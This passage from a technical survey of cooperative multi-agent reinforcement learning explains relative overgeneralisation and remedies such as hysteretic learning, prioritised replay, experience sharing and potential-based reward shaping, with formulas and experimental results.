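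Agents also disturb their partners' learning when they explore. Suppose both agents in the climbing game have found (a, a), and agent 1 correctly values a at 11. Agent 2 then tries b once at random. With a learning rate of 0.1, the reward of −30 cuts agent 1's estimate for a to 6.9, below the 7 available at (b, b). Such disturbances become more frequent as the team grows. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) gives the probability that at least one of $n$ agents explores as $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If ten agents each explore 5% of the time, at least one explores in 40% of steps.

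Reducing exploration over time makes each agent's partner more predictable, but the results depend heavily on how quickly exploration falls. Matignon and colleagues tested independent Q-learning on a game with two best joint actions worth 10, a safe one worth 2 and penalties of −100. They controlled how randomly the agents chose with a temperature, which they multiplied by a constant after every round. Over 1,000 trials, the agents reached a best joint action in none with a constant of 0.9, in 97% with 0.997 and in 73% with 0.998. In the climbing game, agents using the best schedule they found reached the best joint action, (a, a), in only 16% of 500 trials.

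### Why central training does not remove the trap

A central critic can learn the value of every joint action, including the 11, yet the actors may still move away from it. Wei, Wicke and colleagues (2018), in *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning*, show why. The policy gradient for agent $i$ weights each of its actions by

$$Q_i(s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,Q(s,a_i,a_{-i})$$

This is again an average over the partners' current actions (an integral if actions are continuous), so even an accurate critic provides an unhelpful signal. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) confirmed this in the climbing game, where actor-critic agents converged to (c, c) with either separate critics or a central one.

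*Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (2025) reports that in most of the games it considers, the expected policy gradient points away from the best outcome at the start of training. It also cites an earlier finding that MAPPO and MAA2C consistently settle on worse solutions in the same games. The paper had to alter the rewards, including those of the climbing game, to study a different problem.

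In Wei and colleagues' remedy, each agent learns a policy over whole joint actions and then carries out its own part. Training begins with nearly random choices, to search the joint actions broadly, and then quickly concentrates on the most valuable ones. They tested it on a one-step game with two continuous actions, whose rewards form a broad hill with a peak of 0 and a narrow hill with a peak of 10. Their method reached the higher peak in 72% of 50 runs. MADDPG, a well-known method with a central critic, never did. Its actors learn from partners' actions drawn from the replay buffer, which is another way of averaging over them. The drawback of the remedy is that each agent's policy grows with the number of agents.

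QMIX also can't represent the climbing game, because its mixing network doesn't let the team value $Q_{tot}$ fall when an agent's own value $Q_1$ or $Q_2$ rises. If agent 2 plays a, agent 1 earns 11 with a and −30 with b, so a correct table requires $Q_1(a) > Q_1(b)$. If agent 2 plays b, the rewards are −30 and 7, which requires $Q_1(b) > Q_1(a)$, and the two conditions can't both hold. QMIX instead learns the table with the smallest squared error on the joint actions it trains on, and under random play the −30s weigh heavily in that error.

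Weighted QMIX, which Rashid and colleagues proposed in 2020, keeps the restriction but counts some errors less. For a target value $y$, its optimistic version minimises

$$\sum w\,\big(Q_{tot}(s,\mathbf{a}) - y\big)^2, \qquad w = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } Q_{tot}(s,\mathbf{a}) < y \\ \lambda & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. A second, unrestricted network supplies the targets. If $\lambda$ is small, overestimating a bad joint action costs little, while underestimating a good one costs the full amount. For the climbing game, the mixing network could then learn this table:

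| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 11 | 7 | 6 |
| **b** | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| **c** | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Both −30s have become 7, but the highest entry is in the right place, which is all the agents need to choose well. The weighting has a drawback in noisy tasks, because it also gives lucky rewards full weight and unlucky ones a weight of $\lambda$.

Weighting isn't always enough. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses randomly generated games in which most joint actions carry large penalties. With three agents and five actions each, only 5 of the 125 joint actions earn a positive reward. QMIX settled on the smallest positive reward and Weighted QMIX on a moderate one, while the paper's own method reached the largest.

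A more radical option is to drop QMIX's restriction. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) analyses this option for agents that nearly always choose their highest-valued actions. It finds that a solution is unstable if the agents' individual choices don't form the joint action with the highest team value, so training tends to move away from it. The formal analysis covers only one-state games, but unrestricted mixing also outperformed monotonic methods in StarCraft combat and simulated football.

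Changing which joint actions the learner sees can help too. Zhang and colleagues, whose analysis of ε-greedy exploration appeared above, tested QMIX and the simpler VDN, which adds up the agents' values, on three one-step games. Both methods solved the one game that had little risk of miscoordination but failed on the two with penalties. When exploration favoured actions with high optimistic estimates, both solved all three.

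### Learning more from good results than from bad ones

An agent can also escape a misleading average by discounting bad results, on the assumption that its partners caused them. Distributed Q-learning, the optimistic method mentioned earlier, takes this to the limit and never lowers an estimate:

$$Q_i(s,a_i) \leftarrow \max\Big(Q_i(s,a_i),\; r + \gamma \max_{a_i'} Q_i(s',a_i')\Big)$$

Estimates start at the lowest possible reward, and an agent changes its choice only when another action has a strictly higher value. This rule about changing choices stops partners from choosing parts of different joint actions that are equally good. Lauer and Riedmiller proved in 2000 that this method finds an optimal joint policy when neither rewards nor transitions are random.

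Hysteretic Q-learning ignores bad results only partly. It uses a learning rate $\alpha$ for positive TD errors and a smaller rate $\beta$ for negative ones:

$$Q_i(s,a_i) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a_i) + \begin{cases} \alpha\,\delta & \text{if } \delta \ge 0 \\ \beta\,\delta & \text{if } \delta < 0 \end{cases}$$

With $\beta = 0.01$, the exploratory mistake that lowered agent 1's estimate from 11 to 6.9 would lower it only to 10.6. The smaller rate also changes the values at which the estimates settle, where upward and downward corrections balance. The next table lists these values for agent 1 in the climbing game, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and a random partner. In the last column, (b, b) gives 14 or 0 with equal probability instead of always giving 7.

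| $\beta$ | a | b | c | b with a random reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary Q-learning) | −6.3 | −5.7 | 1.7 | −5.7 |
| 0.01 | 6.7 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 6.1 |
| 0.001 | 10.5 | 6.6 | 4.9 | 12.9 |
| 0 (as in distributed Q-learning) | 11 | 7 | 5 | 14 |

With $\beta = 0.01$, action a ranks highest even when the partner acts at random. But smaller values of $\beta$ fail when the reward itself is random, because the agent treats a lucky 14 as what b would earn with a good partner. The value of $\beta$ therefore has to be small enough that the agent largely ignores low rewards caused by its partners' mistakes, but large enough that it still learns from low rewards caused by chance.

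Matignon and colleagues found this pattern in 500 trials per game. Their fully random version gives every cell two equally likely rewards. These keep the cell's original average except at (c, b), where the average rises from 0 to 6:

| Share of trials ending at the best joint action | Fixed rewards | Random reward at (b, b) only | All rewards random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed Q-learning | 100% | 7% | not tested |
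| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 58% |

Recursive FMQ makes a learner more optimistic about an action the more often that action's best reward recurs. It tracks each action's average reward $Q$, its best reward $Q_{max}$ and the frequency $F$ with which the best reward recurs, and rates the action at $(1-F)\,Q + F\,Q_{max}$. A reward of 14 that keeps alternating with zeros therefore gets less weight than an 11 that recurs reliably once the partner cooperates. The method works only in one-step games.

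The trade-off persists in tasks with several steps. In one of Matignon and colleagues' tests, the first agent chooses between a safe route worth 7 and a better route, where both agents must then pick matching actions or lose 100. With fixed rewards, ordinary Q-learning found the better route in 6% of 200 trials, while distributed and hysteretic Q-learning found it every time. When the safe route gave 14 or 0 at random, distributed Q-learning never found the better route and hysteretic Q-learning found it in 39% of trials.

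Poor sensors can have the same effect as random rewards. In a pursuit task, four predators with coarse vision had to surround a prey, and situations that looked identical to an agent could have different outcomes. Agents using distributed Q-learning didn't learn to coordinate in this task, although agents using ordinary Q-learning eventually did.

Lenient learning reduces optimism over time. Each pair of state and action has a temperature $T$ that falls whenever the agent chooses that action. In a common form of the method, the agent always learns from positive TD errors but ignores a negative one with probability

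$$\ell(s,a_i) = 1 - e^{-k\,T(s,a_i)},$$

where $k$ is a constant. Early on, when partners are mostly exploring, the agent ignores most bad results. Later it learns from nearly all of them, so its estimates can correct for luck. The method depends on good timing: if the temperature falls before the partners have learned their parts, the misleading average returns. Matignon and colleagues left lenient learning out of their experiments because they found its settings too hard to tune.

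*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies optimism to policy-gradient methods, treating it as a preference for risky actions with high possible returns. In a two-agent grid task, ordinary updates led mostly to a safe but inferior position, while optimistic updates led mostly to the best one. That experiment used exact values, so it didn't test whether the agents could estimate them from limited experience.

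### Imagining a better next state

In MaxMax Q-learning, from Zhu and colleagues, an agent learns optimistically from the best next state an action can lead to, even if it has seldom reached that state. In an environment without randomness, repeating an action in the same state can lead to different next states only because the agent's partners acted differently, so the best of these is the one that ideal partners would bring about.

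For each state and action, two networks estimate a low and a high value (the 5% and 95% quantiles) for every coordinate of the next state. The agent draws samples between these bounds, adds the next state that really occurred, and calls this set $\hat S$. Its learning target is

$$y_i = \max_{\hat s' \in \hat S}\Big(R_i(s,\hat s') + \gamma \max_{a_i'} Q_i(\hat s',a_i')\Big)$$

where $R_i$ is a learned estimate of the reward. Zhu and colleagues proved that if the best state in the set is always within a distance $\epsilon$ of the true best next state, the error in the learned values is at most $K\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ for some constant $K$. The proof requires smooth reward and value functions and assumes that the set contains only reachable states, which a learned model can't guarantee. The number of samples needed for a good match may also grow exponentially with the number of coordinates.

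In the main experiments, two agents had to enter a target area together and lost points if only one did. Zhu and colleagues trained each method for 500,000 steps with eight random seeds. With a penalty of 0.2 for entering alone, MaxMax Q-learning had a mean return of −15.7, compared with −19.1 for a hysteretic method and −30.9 for an ordinary independent learner. With a penalty of 0.5, MaxMax Q-learning fell only slightly, to −18.0, while the other two fell to −50.1 and −60.3. On a simulated running robot, its lead over the best rival was well within the margin of error.

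MaxMax Q-learning also did well as teams grew from two to five agents in a game where all agents must gather near the centre. But success didn't become rarer for the larger teams, because the game enlarges the best region as it adds agents. By the game's formula, that region takes up about 1.3% of all positions for two agents and 6.2% for five. A predator task that rewarded agents only for catching the prey tests sparse rewards more directly, and MaxMax Q-learning beat all its rivals there too.

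It remained the best method when Zhu and colleagues added random noise to the rewards or the agents' movements. The reward noise was mild, with a standard deviation of at most 0.1 in a game whose two peaks are worth 1 and 0.3, and the learned reward model can also average out such noise. Large random movements would be a harder test, because the agent could wrongly credit a lucky transition to a good partner.

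### Agreeing on a joint action

Agents can avoid guessing their partners' actions by coordinating their choices. Sheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Negotiated Reasoning*, proved that this can eliminate relative overgeneralisation if each agent's model of its partners matches their part of the optimal joint policy during training and their actual behaviour during execution.

Their algorithm starts from a set of random joint actions and adjusts them over many rounds towards those with higher values. The agents adjust their actions in a fixed order, each taking into account the actions of those before it. A temperature parameter keeps the joint actions varied at first, then falls towards zero so that the agents end up with a single best choice. Sheng and colleagues proved that the resulting policies converge to an optimal joint policy if the agents follow this order, have finite sets of actions,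 adjust their actions for enough rounds and lower the temperature far enough. The version in the proof also needs a model of the environment.

The practical version replaces the negotiation with neural networks, to which the proof doesn't directly apply, and the experiments use continuous actions. During execution, agents generate their actions from shared random numbers. This lets them make matching random choices, much like the shared exploration draw in the earlier example, but it requires a common source of random numbers or some communication.

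Sheng and colleagues extended Wei and colleagues' two-hill game to three agents and trained each method with five seeds. When the higher hill was narrowest, their method averaged 9.71 out of 10. All five rivals scored slightly below 0, including a lenient method that had scored 9.54 when the hill was twice as wide. In a second task, four agents steered two particles and earned 5 if both reached a landmark together, but lost 2 if only one did. Their method averaged 4.76, and no rival scored above 0. Without shared random numbers, their method got stuck on the lower hill in the hardest version of the first task.

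These tests involved only three or four agents. The last agent in the order must consider all the others, which Sheng and colleagues name as the main obstacle to larger teams. Letting each agent consider only a few others would reduce the work, but it could break the nested order the proof depends on. CURO, a curriculum discussed below, instead tackles relative overgeneralisation by changing the tasks the agents train on.

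## Prioritised replay: rehearsing rare successes

A replay buffer lets agents train on one success many times, but only if the batches they draw from the buffer include that success. In *Prioritized Experience Replay*, Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015) made a single agent sample steps with large prediction errors more often. Researchers have since applied the method to teams of agents, hoping that the agents will learn from a rare joint success before it drops out of the buffer.

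### How the method draws its batches

The buffer holds transitions. Each is a record of one step: the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation. In the main version of the method, transition $i$ has the priority

$$p_i = |\delta_i| + c,$$

where $\delta_i$ is its TD error when the learner last trained on it, and $c$ is a small constant that gives every transition some chance. The learner draws transition $i$ with probability

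$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^\alpha}{\sum_k p_k^\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0$ all transitions are equally likely to be drawn, and a larger $\alpha$ favours large errors more strongly. New transitions have no TD error yet, so they enter with the highest priority in the buffer. After that, a transition's priority changes only when the learner draws it. A second version sorts the buffer by error and uses $p_i = 1/\text{rank}(i)$, which makes it less sensitive to a few extreme errors.

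Schaul and colleagues found several problems with always picking the transition with the largest error, although doing so would be simpler. The learner would train repeatedly on a small set of transitions and might overfit to them. It might also never return to a transition whose first error was small.

Suppose a buffer of 100,000 transitions contains 10 successes. The successes have TD errors of 1 and all other transitions have errors of 0.01. With batches of 32, the exponent makes a large difference:

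| $\alpha$ | Chance that one draw is a success | Average wait for a success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (uniform) | 0.01% | 312 batches |
| 0.6 | 0.16% | 20 batches |
| 1 | 0.99% | 3 batches |

Replaying some outcomes more often than they occur also distorts the learner's averages. If an action succeeds by luck once in a hundred tries, extra replays of that success make the action look better than it is. To correct for this, the learner multiplies each update by an importance weight,

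$$w_i = \left(\frac{1}{N\,P(i)}\right)^\beta,$$

where $N$ is the number of transitions in the buffer. It then divides the weights by the largest one, so that they only ever shrink an update.

In the example with $\alpha = 0.6$, the learner draws each success about 16 times as often as under uniform sampling. With $\beta = 1$, each of those updates has about a sixteenth of its normal strength. The average update is the same as under uniform sampling, but the learner takes many small steps towards the success instead of a few large ones. With $\beta = 0.4$, each update has about a third of its normal strength, so successes count roughly five times as much as under uniform sampling. Schaul and colleagues started with $\beta = 0.4$ and raised it to 1 by the end of training because they reasoned that bias matters most when the values are close to settling.

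"Prioritized Experience Replay" first tested prioritised replay on a row of $n$ states, each with one right and one wrong action. A wrong action ends the episode, and only the end of the row gives a reward, so random play succeeds with probability $2^{-n}$. Every learner received a memory that already contained one success. Prioritised replay needed orders of magnitude fewer updates than uniform replay to learn the values. On 57 Atari games, it raised the median score of a strong learner from 111% to 128% of the human level and made learning about twice as fast.

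These tests all used a single agent. Prioritised replay can help a team only if the buffer already contains a success, the success has a large TD error compared with other transitions, and the actions that led to it still work now that the partners behave differently.

### When the buffer holds no success

The toy game from earlier, with five actions per agent and one rewarded joint action, shows where prioritised replay can matter. If the agents choose at random, a buffer of 100,000 attempts contains about 800 successes for a team of three, so even uniform sampling in batches of 32 draws a success about once every four batches. For seven agents, the buffer contains one or two successes, and prioritising them can make a large difference. For ten agents, the chance that it contains any is about 1%. Until the first success arrives, the TD errors carry no information about the task, so priorities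 based on them can't help.

Molinghen, Avalos and colleagues (2024), in *Laser Learning Environment*, tested a task in which the important actions earn no reward. Four agents must cross a 12-by-13 grid with three coloured laser beams. An agent can safely block a beam of its own colour to let the others through, but a beam of any other colour kills it and ends the episode. The team earns 1 point for each gem it collects, 1 for each agent that reaches an exit and 1 more when all have done so. It loses 1 for each death and earns nothing for blocking a beam. The best score is 9, and a good team needs about 30 steps.

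None of the three standard algorithms, including QMIX, ever reached a score of 9, and at most half of the agents reached an exit. The agents learned to cross beams together without dying, but they failed to get the whole team past them. Molinghen and colleagues then added prioritised replay to VDN, the best of the three, and concluded that it hindered exploration in this kind of task. This is probably because TD errors are largest where the team already gains or loses points, such as at a gem within easy reach. Replaying those steps more often does not teach the agents to stand in a beam for their partners.

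Prioritised replay also doesn't stop successes from leaving the buffer. Schaul and colleagues took the contents of the buffer as given, though they suggested that priorities could decide what to erase. They mention an earlier method that sorts experiences by whether the reward was positive or negative and takes a fixed share of each batch from each group. On a task with sparse rewards, this would put successes in every batch once the team has found some. But if a quarter of each batch of 32 came from the same 10 successes, the learner would see each of them in most batches and could easily overfit.

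### When large errors mark the wrong steps

A partner's mistake can produce a larger TD error than a success. In the climbing game, agent 1 values action a at about −6.3 when its partner acts at random. The TD error is therefore 17.3 for the reward of 11 and −23.7 for the penalty of −30. Priority depends only on the error's magnitude, so with $\alpha = 0.6$ the agent replays each penalty about 1.2 times as often as each success. Without importance weights, its estimate for a would settle near −8.1, lower than under uniform replay. Prioritised replay can therefore worsen relative overgeneralisation.

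Schaul and colleagues considered giving positive errors higher priority than negative errors of the same size, because positive errors are more likely to be informative. Hysteretic learning treats the two differently for a similar reason. Schaul and colleagues' preliminary experiments were inconclusive, but they involved only single agents, which have no partners' mistakes to discount.

Transitions with random rewards also keep a high priority after there is nothing more to learn from them. If an action gives 14 or 0 with equal probability, its average reward is 7, so every outcome has an error of about 7 however long the agent trains. Schaul and colleagues suggested prioritising transitions by how much their error had changed since their last replay, but this did no better in their early tests, which used mostly predictable environments.

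Priorities can also be out of date. Training on the last step of a delivery creates a new error at the step before, but that step's stored priority stays low until the learner draws it again. In the example with 10 successes, the learner would draw one of the 10 preceding steps only about once in 313 batches, no more often than under uniform sampling. Schaul and colleagues proposed raising the priority of the preceding step whenever a transition causes a large update. Learners that replay whole episodes avoid most of this problem, because each replay includes all the steps that led to the reward.

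### When partners have changed

A stored success can later mislead an independent learner. Suppose robot 1 has stored a success from gripping the crate, but robot 2 has since stopped gripping. Robot 1 learns from recent failures that gripping is worth nothing, so the old success keeps a TD error near 1. Prioritised replay then replays it often, even though gripping would now fail. QMIX is less exposed because it trains on the whole team's actions, and the recorded reward is still correct for the stored joint action.

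Early researchers avoided stale experience by switching replay off or keeping only a short, recent buffer, but this lost much of replay's sample efficiency. *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes another approach, in which all agents draw their experience from the same period of an episode. Both robots then rehearse the same grip, whereas with separate draws one might rehearse it while the other trains on something else.

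Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, developed two remedies that keep the old data. The first weights each transition by how likely the partners would be to repeat their actions now:

$$\frac{\pi_{-i}^{\text{now}}(a_{-i}\mid s)}{\pi_{-i}^{\text{then}}(a_{-i}\mid s)}$$

If robot 2's probability of gripping was 0.2 when the robots made the delivery and is now 0.02, the success gets a weight of 0.1. If the probability has risen to 0.9, the weight is 4.5. These weights adjust for the change in robot 2's behaviour, whereas those of Schaul and colleagues correct for uneven sampling.

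The ratio is a product over all partners, so it varies widely in large teams. If each of nine partners is half as likely to repeat its action, the ratio is about 0.002. Foerster and colleagues therefore limited the weights to between 0.01 and 2 and adjusted them for the number of agents. The ratio is only approximate when agents see part of the state.

The second remedy adds a "fingerprint" to each agent's observation, consisting of the training iteration number and the exploration rate $\varepsilon$ at that time. The value network can then learn that gripping was worth little when partners acted mostly at random and more once they had learned their parts. The agent uses the current fingerprint when it acts. Old experience can still help it learn about the environment without being mistaken for evidence of how its partners behave now.

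Foerster and colleagues tested both remedies in StarCraft battles with three or five marines on each side. Agents without replay did worst, behind even those with ordinary replay in every setting. Fingerprints greatly improved agents whose networks had no memory of earlier steps, while importance weights helped only slightly. As exploration fell, most weights became tiny, so few transitions had much effect. Combining the two remedies brought no further gain. For agents with memory, neither remedy helped in the three-marine battles, apparently because these agents could tell from their partners' seemingly random moves that an episode came from early in training. The experiment tested whether old data could mislead agents. It did not test whether they could learn from a rare success, because the team was rewarded for damage as it happened.

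### Priorities that depend on the whole team

Mei, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MAC-PO*, derived weights for teams by asking which ones would bring the current joint policy closest to an optimal one. To make the problem solvable, they minimised an upper limit on the difference in return. In the version they used in practice, the weight is proportional to

$$|Q-y|\; e^{-|Q-Q^*|}\left(1+\sum_i (1-\pi_i)\prod_{j\ne i}\pi_j\right)$$

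Here $Q$ is the value of the recorded joint action, $y$ is its learning target, $Q^*$ is an estimate of its optimal value, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that agent $i$ would now choose its recorded action. The theory also includes a factor that gives more weight to transitions the current policy would visit often, but the algorithm omits it because it is hard to compute.

The first factor is the TD error. The second reduces the weight of transitions whose values are still far from the optimum, which can include rare successes. This factor is 0.37 if the team still undervalues a success by 1, but it would be about 0.00005 if the same task gave a reward of 10 and the team undervalued the success by 10.

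The last factor is 1 plus the probability that exactly one agent would depart from the recorded joint action, so it lies between 1 and 2. If two robots now grip reliably and a third does not, a stored three-robot success gets nearly double weight. But if two or more robots have settled on other actions, the factor is close to 1. It therefore helps little in the zero-reward equilibria described earlier, where at least two agents are wrong.

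In StarCraft combat, Mei and colleagues compared MAC-PO's weights with weights based only on TD error and with three other single-agent schemes, all added to QMIX. MAC-PO won most often on all three maps. When they removed one factor at a time on one map, the final win rate fell by 18% without the team factor, 15% without the TD error and 10% without the value factor. In a task where eight predators are penalised if one catches prey alone, MAC-PO finished about level with Weighted QMIX but learned faster.

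These comparisons do not test whether drawing successes more often helps. Mei and colleagues drew batches uniformly and applied the weights to the squared errors, and they reimplemented Schaul and colleagues' scheme the same way. Weighting the errors gives the same average gradient as drawing successes more often, but a rare success is still drawn just as rarely and causes one large update when it is.

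Computing the weights also takes time. *AccMER* (Gogineni, Mei and colleagues, 2023) saved time by reusing the same high-priority transitions for several training steps instead of fetching new data from memory at each step. With 32 agents, this cut total training time by 25.4% compared with MAC-PO, with no notable loss of reward. The method did not reduce the number of environment steps the agents needed.

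### Sharing successes between agents

Agents with separate networks can also learn from one another's experience. When two agents reach a goal from opposite sides, each can then learn both approaches from a single success. Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020), in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used this idea in an on-policy method called SEAC. Each agent $i$ minimises the loss

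$$-\log \pi_i(a_i\mid o_i)\,\delta_i \;-\; \lambda\sum_{k\ne i}\frac{\pi_i(a_k\mid o_k)}{\pi_k(a_k\mid o_k)}\log\pi_i(a_k\mid o_k)\,\delta_{i,k}$$

The first term uses the agent's own observation and action. The second uses those of every other agent $k$, where $\delta_{i,k}$ is the TD error of agent $k$'s step, computed with agent $i$'s critic. The ratio corrects for the two agents having different policies, so an agent learns less from actions it is less likely to try itself. If agent $k$ chose an action with probability 0.5 and agent $i$ would choose it with probability 0.1, the step gets a weight of 0.2.

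Christianos and colleagues tested SEAC on four sparse-reward tasks, using five seeds. In the hardest warehouse task, its final return was about 70% higher than that of independent learners and 160% higher than that of agents sharing one policy. On the largest foraging grid, independent learners made no progress, while SEAC agents learned to collect some of the food. In StarCraft combat with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, however, SEAC agents learned only to run away from the enemy. Sharing experience helped less with Q-learning.

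Gerstgrasser, Danino and Keren suggested in *Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that the Q-learning agents had shared too much experience. In their method, SUPER, each agent keeps its own buffer and sends the others only its transitions with the largest TD errors. In one version, an agent shares a new transition if its error ranks in, say, the top tenth of the last 1,500. The other agents add these transitions to their buffers and train as usual.

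The clearest result came from Pursuit, a task in which several agents must tag a target from different sides to earn any reward. After 800,000 steps, the total reward was 454.5 with SUPER and 181.4 without sharing. Both groups used prioritised replay, so the difference came from sharing. Sharing all transitions, or a random selection as small as SUPER's, brought no significant gain. Sharing between 1% and 10% of transitions worked best. SEAC did worse in Pursuit than agents that shared nothing, and it needed about 8 million steps to catch up.

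SUPER requires agents with the same actions and observations, and an environment that responds to each agent in the same way. It also assumes a transition that surprised one agent will be useful to another, which is less likely when agents have different roles. All the experiments gave agents separate rewards. Gerstgrasser and colleagues point out that a shared reward would add the problem of dividing credit among the agents, since an agent might send its partners a transition that had nothing to do with the team's success.

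### Remembering the best return

An episodic memory records the highest return the agents have seen from each situation and uses it to guide their learned values. In the crate task, the memory records a return for the starting position after a single delivery, whereas ordinary Q-learning needs about 50 passes to carry the reward back to that position.

*Efficient Episodic Memory Utilization of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this approach with a method called EMU. EMU learns a representation of states that lets it find similar ones in memory, and it adds an incentive for reaching states marked there as desirable. EMC, covered below with intrinsic rewards, combines episodic memory with curiosity.

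As with distributed Q-learning, a partner's mistake cannot erase a success, but a lucky return can mislead the agents. If the team has found only a mediocre result, the memory may also lead the agents to keep repeating it.

### Recent use in teams

Few experiments on teams change only the prioritisation, and the laser task is the clearest of them. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Sparse-Reward, Partially Observable 3D Environments* (Kellerman, 2026) describes a more favourable result from a master's project by De Wet Denkema at Stellenbosch University. Two robots in a simulation based on the video game Portal 2 had to press buttons, create portals and walk through them in the right order before time ran out.

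Denkema started with QMIX and added:

- several copies of the environment that gathered experience in parallel;
- prioritised replay;
- burn-in, which runs the network through some earlier steps before training so that its memory has the right context;
- standardised rewards;
- n-step returns, which count the actual rewards of several steps before relying on a prediction.

In the ablation, the agents needed this whole combination to succeed. Two other additions, noisy networks (which explore by adding randomness to the network's weights) and a rescaling of the value function, lowered performance in every trial, and Denkema dropped them. Kellerman reports no completion rates, so it is unclear how much prioritised replay contributed.

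Molinghen and colleagues had found that prioritised replay and n-step returns hindered exploration. One possible reason Denkema's results differed is that the robots first practised on simpler puzzles, such as pressing a single button, so their buffers would have contained successes from early on. Kellerman describes this curriculum of starting with simpler puzzles as essential.

Prioritised replay is still not a standard part of QMIX. *MA-JEPA* (2026) compares its method, which learns a model of the environment, with an optimised version of QMIX that has prioritised replay switched off. This version of QMIX stores 5,000 whole episodes and trains on 128 at a time, so even a single successful episode is sampled about once every 39 batches. Prioritisation therefore has less to improve than it would in a buffer of 100,000 separate steps.

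## Reward shaping: adding hints without changing the task

Prioritised replay can reuse a success only after the team has had one. Reward shaping gives the agents something to learn from before their first success. During training, the designer adds a second reward $F$ to the task reward $R$, such as a small reward for moving towards the crate. The agents learn from $R+F$, but the designer still judges them by $R$ alone. The agents may learn to collect $F$ and neglect the task.

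Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of hint that avoids this risk. The designer chooses a potential function $\Phi$, which gives every state a score, and rewards only the change in score:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ must be the learner's own discount factor. Moving to a state with a higher score gives a positive hint, and moving back gives a negative one of about the same size. Ng and colleagues proved that such hints leave a single agent's optimal policies unchanged, whatever scores the designer picks.

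### Why the hints cancel out

The proof adds up the discounted hints over $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every score between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and only the first and last terms remain. The agent can't influence $\Phi(s_0)$, the score of its starting state. If the task never ends and the scores are bounded, the other term shrinks to zero.

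In an episodic task, that other term would depend on where the agent stopped, so the designer has to remove it, usually by setting $\Phi = 0$ in every terminal state. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) credits this condition to Grześ (2017) and notes that it wasn't part of the original theorem.

With the condition in place, every policy's return changes by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, and the policies keep their order. The same sum from any later state gives

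$$Q_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s),$$

so all actions in a state lose the same amount and the best one stays best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other form of hint can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, so a designer who wants to use one safely has to know more about the environment.

### Two robots approach the crate

Suppose both robots start four squares from the crate, with $\gamma = 0.99$. The potential rises by 0.1 for each square that either robot has come closer. It reaches 0.8 when both stand next to the crate, stays there while they carry it, and is 0 once the episode has ended. A delivery in ten steps then looks like this:

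| Step | $\Phi$ before | $\Phi$ after | Hint | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: both move closer | 0 | 0.2 | 0.198 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.196 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.194 | 0 |
| 4: both reach the crate | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.192 | 0 |
| 5 to 9: carrying, each step | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.008 | 0 |
| 10: delivery | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | 1 |

The discounted hints add up to exactly 0 because the starting score was 0. But they arrive early, so the first step towards the crate now produces a TD error of 0.198 instead of 0. Pacing back and forth adds nothing to the total, since stepping back gives a hint of −0.2 one step later, and $0.198 - 0.99 \times 0.2 = 0$.

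The delivery still gives a net reward of 0.2 after the hint rewards are subtracted. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, recommend keeping the highest potential below the goal reward so that the final step stays attractive.

The terminal condition is easy to get wrong. If half of all attempts to carry the crate end with the robots dropping it, which ends the episode, an attempt is worth about $0.5 \times 0.99^9 \approx 0.46$. If the designer sets the potential to 0 after a delivery or a drop but forgets to do so at the time limit, step 50, two robots that stand beside the crate keep $0.99^{50} \times 0.8 \approx 0.48$, so they would learn to wait instead of carrying it.

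For a learner that stores its values in a table, these hints have the same effect as starting every estimate at $\Phi(s)$ instead of 0. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved this for any agent that chooses actions by the differences between their values, as ε-greedy agents do. Experience corrects these starting estimates, which is a problem when rewards are rare. If the robots often reach the crate but never deliver it, they learn that later penalties cancel the bonus for reaching it, and they become less inclined to go there. The hints therefore have to lead to a success before experience corrects the estimates.

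### What carries over to teams

*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extended the theorem to several agents. If the policies of all the other agents are fixed, an agent's hints add up to the same constant whatever it does, so its best responses don't change. Since a Nash equilibrium consists of mutual best responses, the game has the same Nash equilibria with or without the hints. Each agent can have its own potential function, and some can have none.

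When a team shares a reward, the original theorem also guarantees that the best joint policy stays the best after hints are added, because a central controller that picks joint actions counts as a single agent. But a robot still can't tell from a shared hint whether its own step or its partner's produced it. Difference rewards, covered in the next section, address this problem.

Designers often want to revise the scores during training. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that they can do so if the hint uses each state's score at the moment the agent arrived there:

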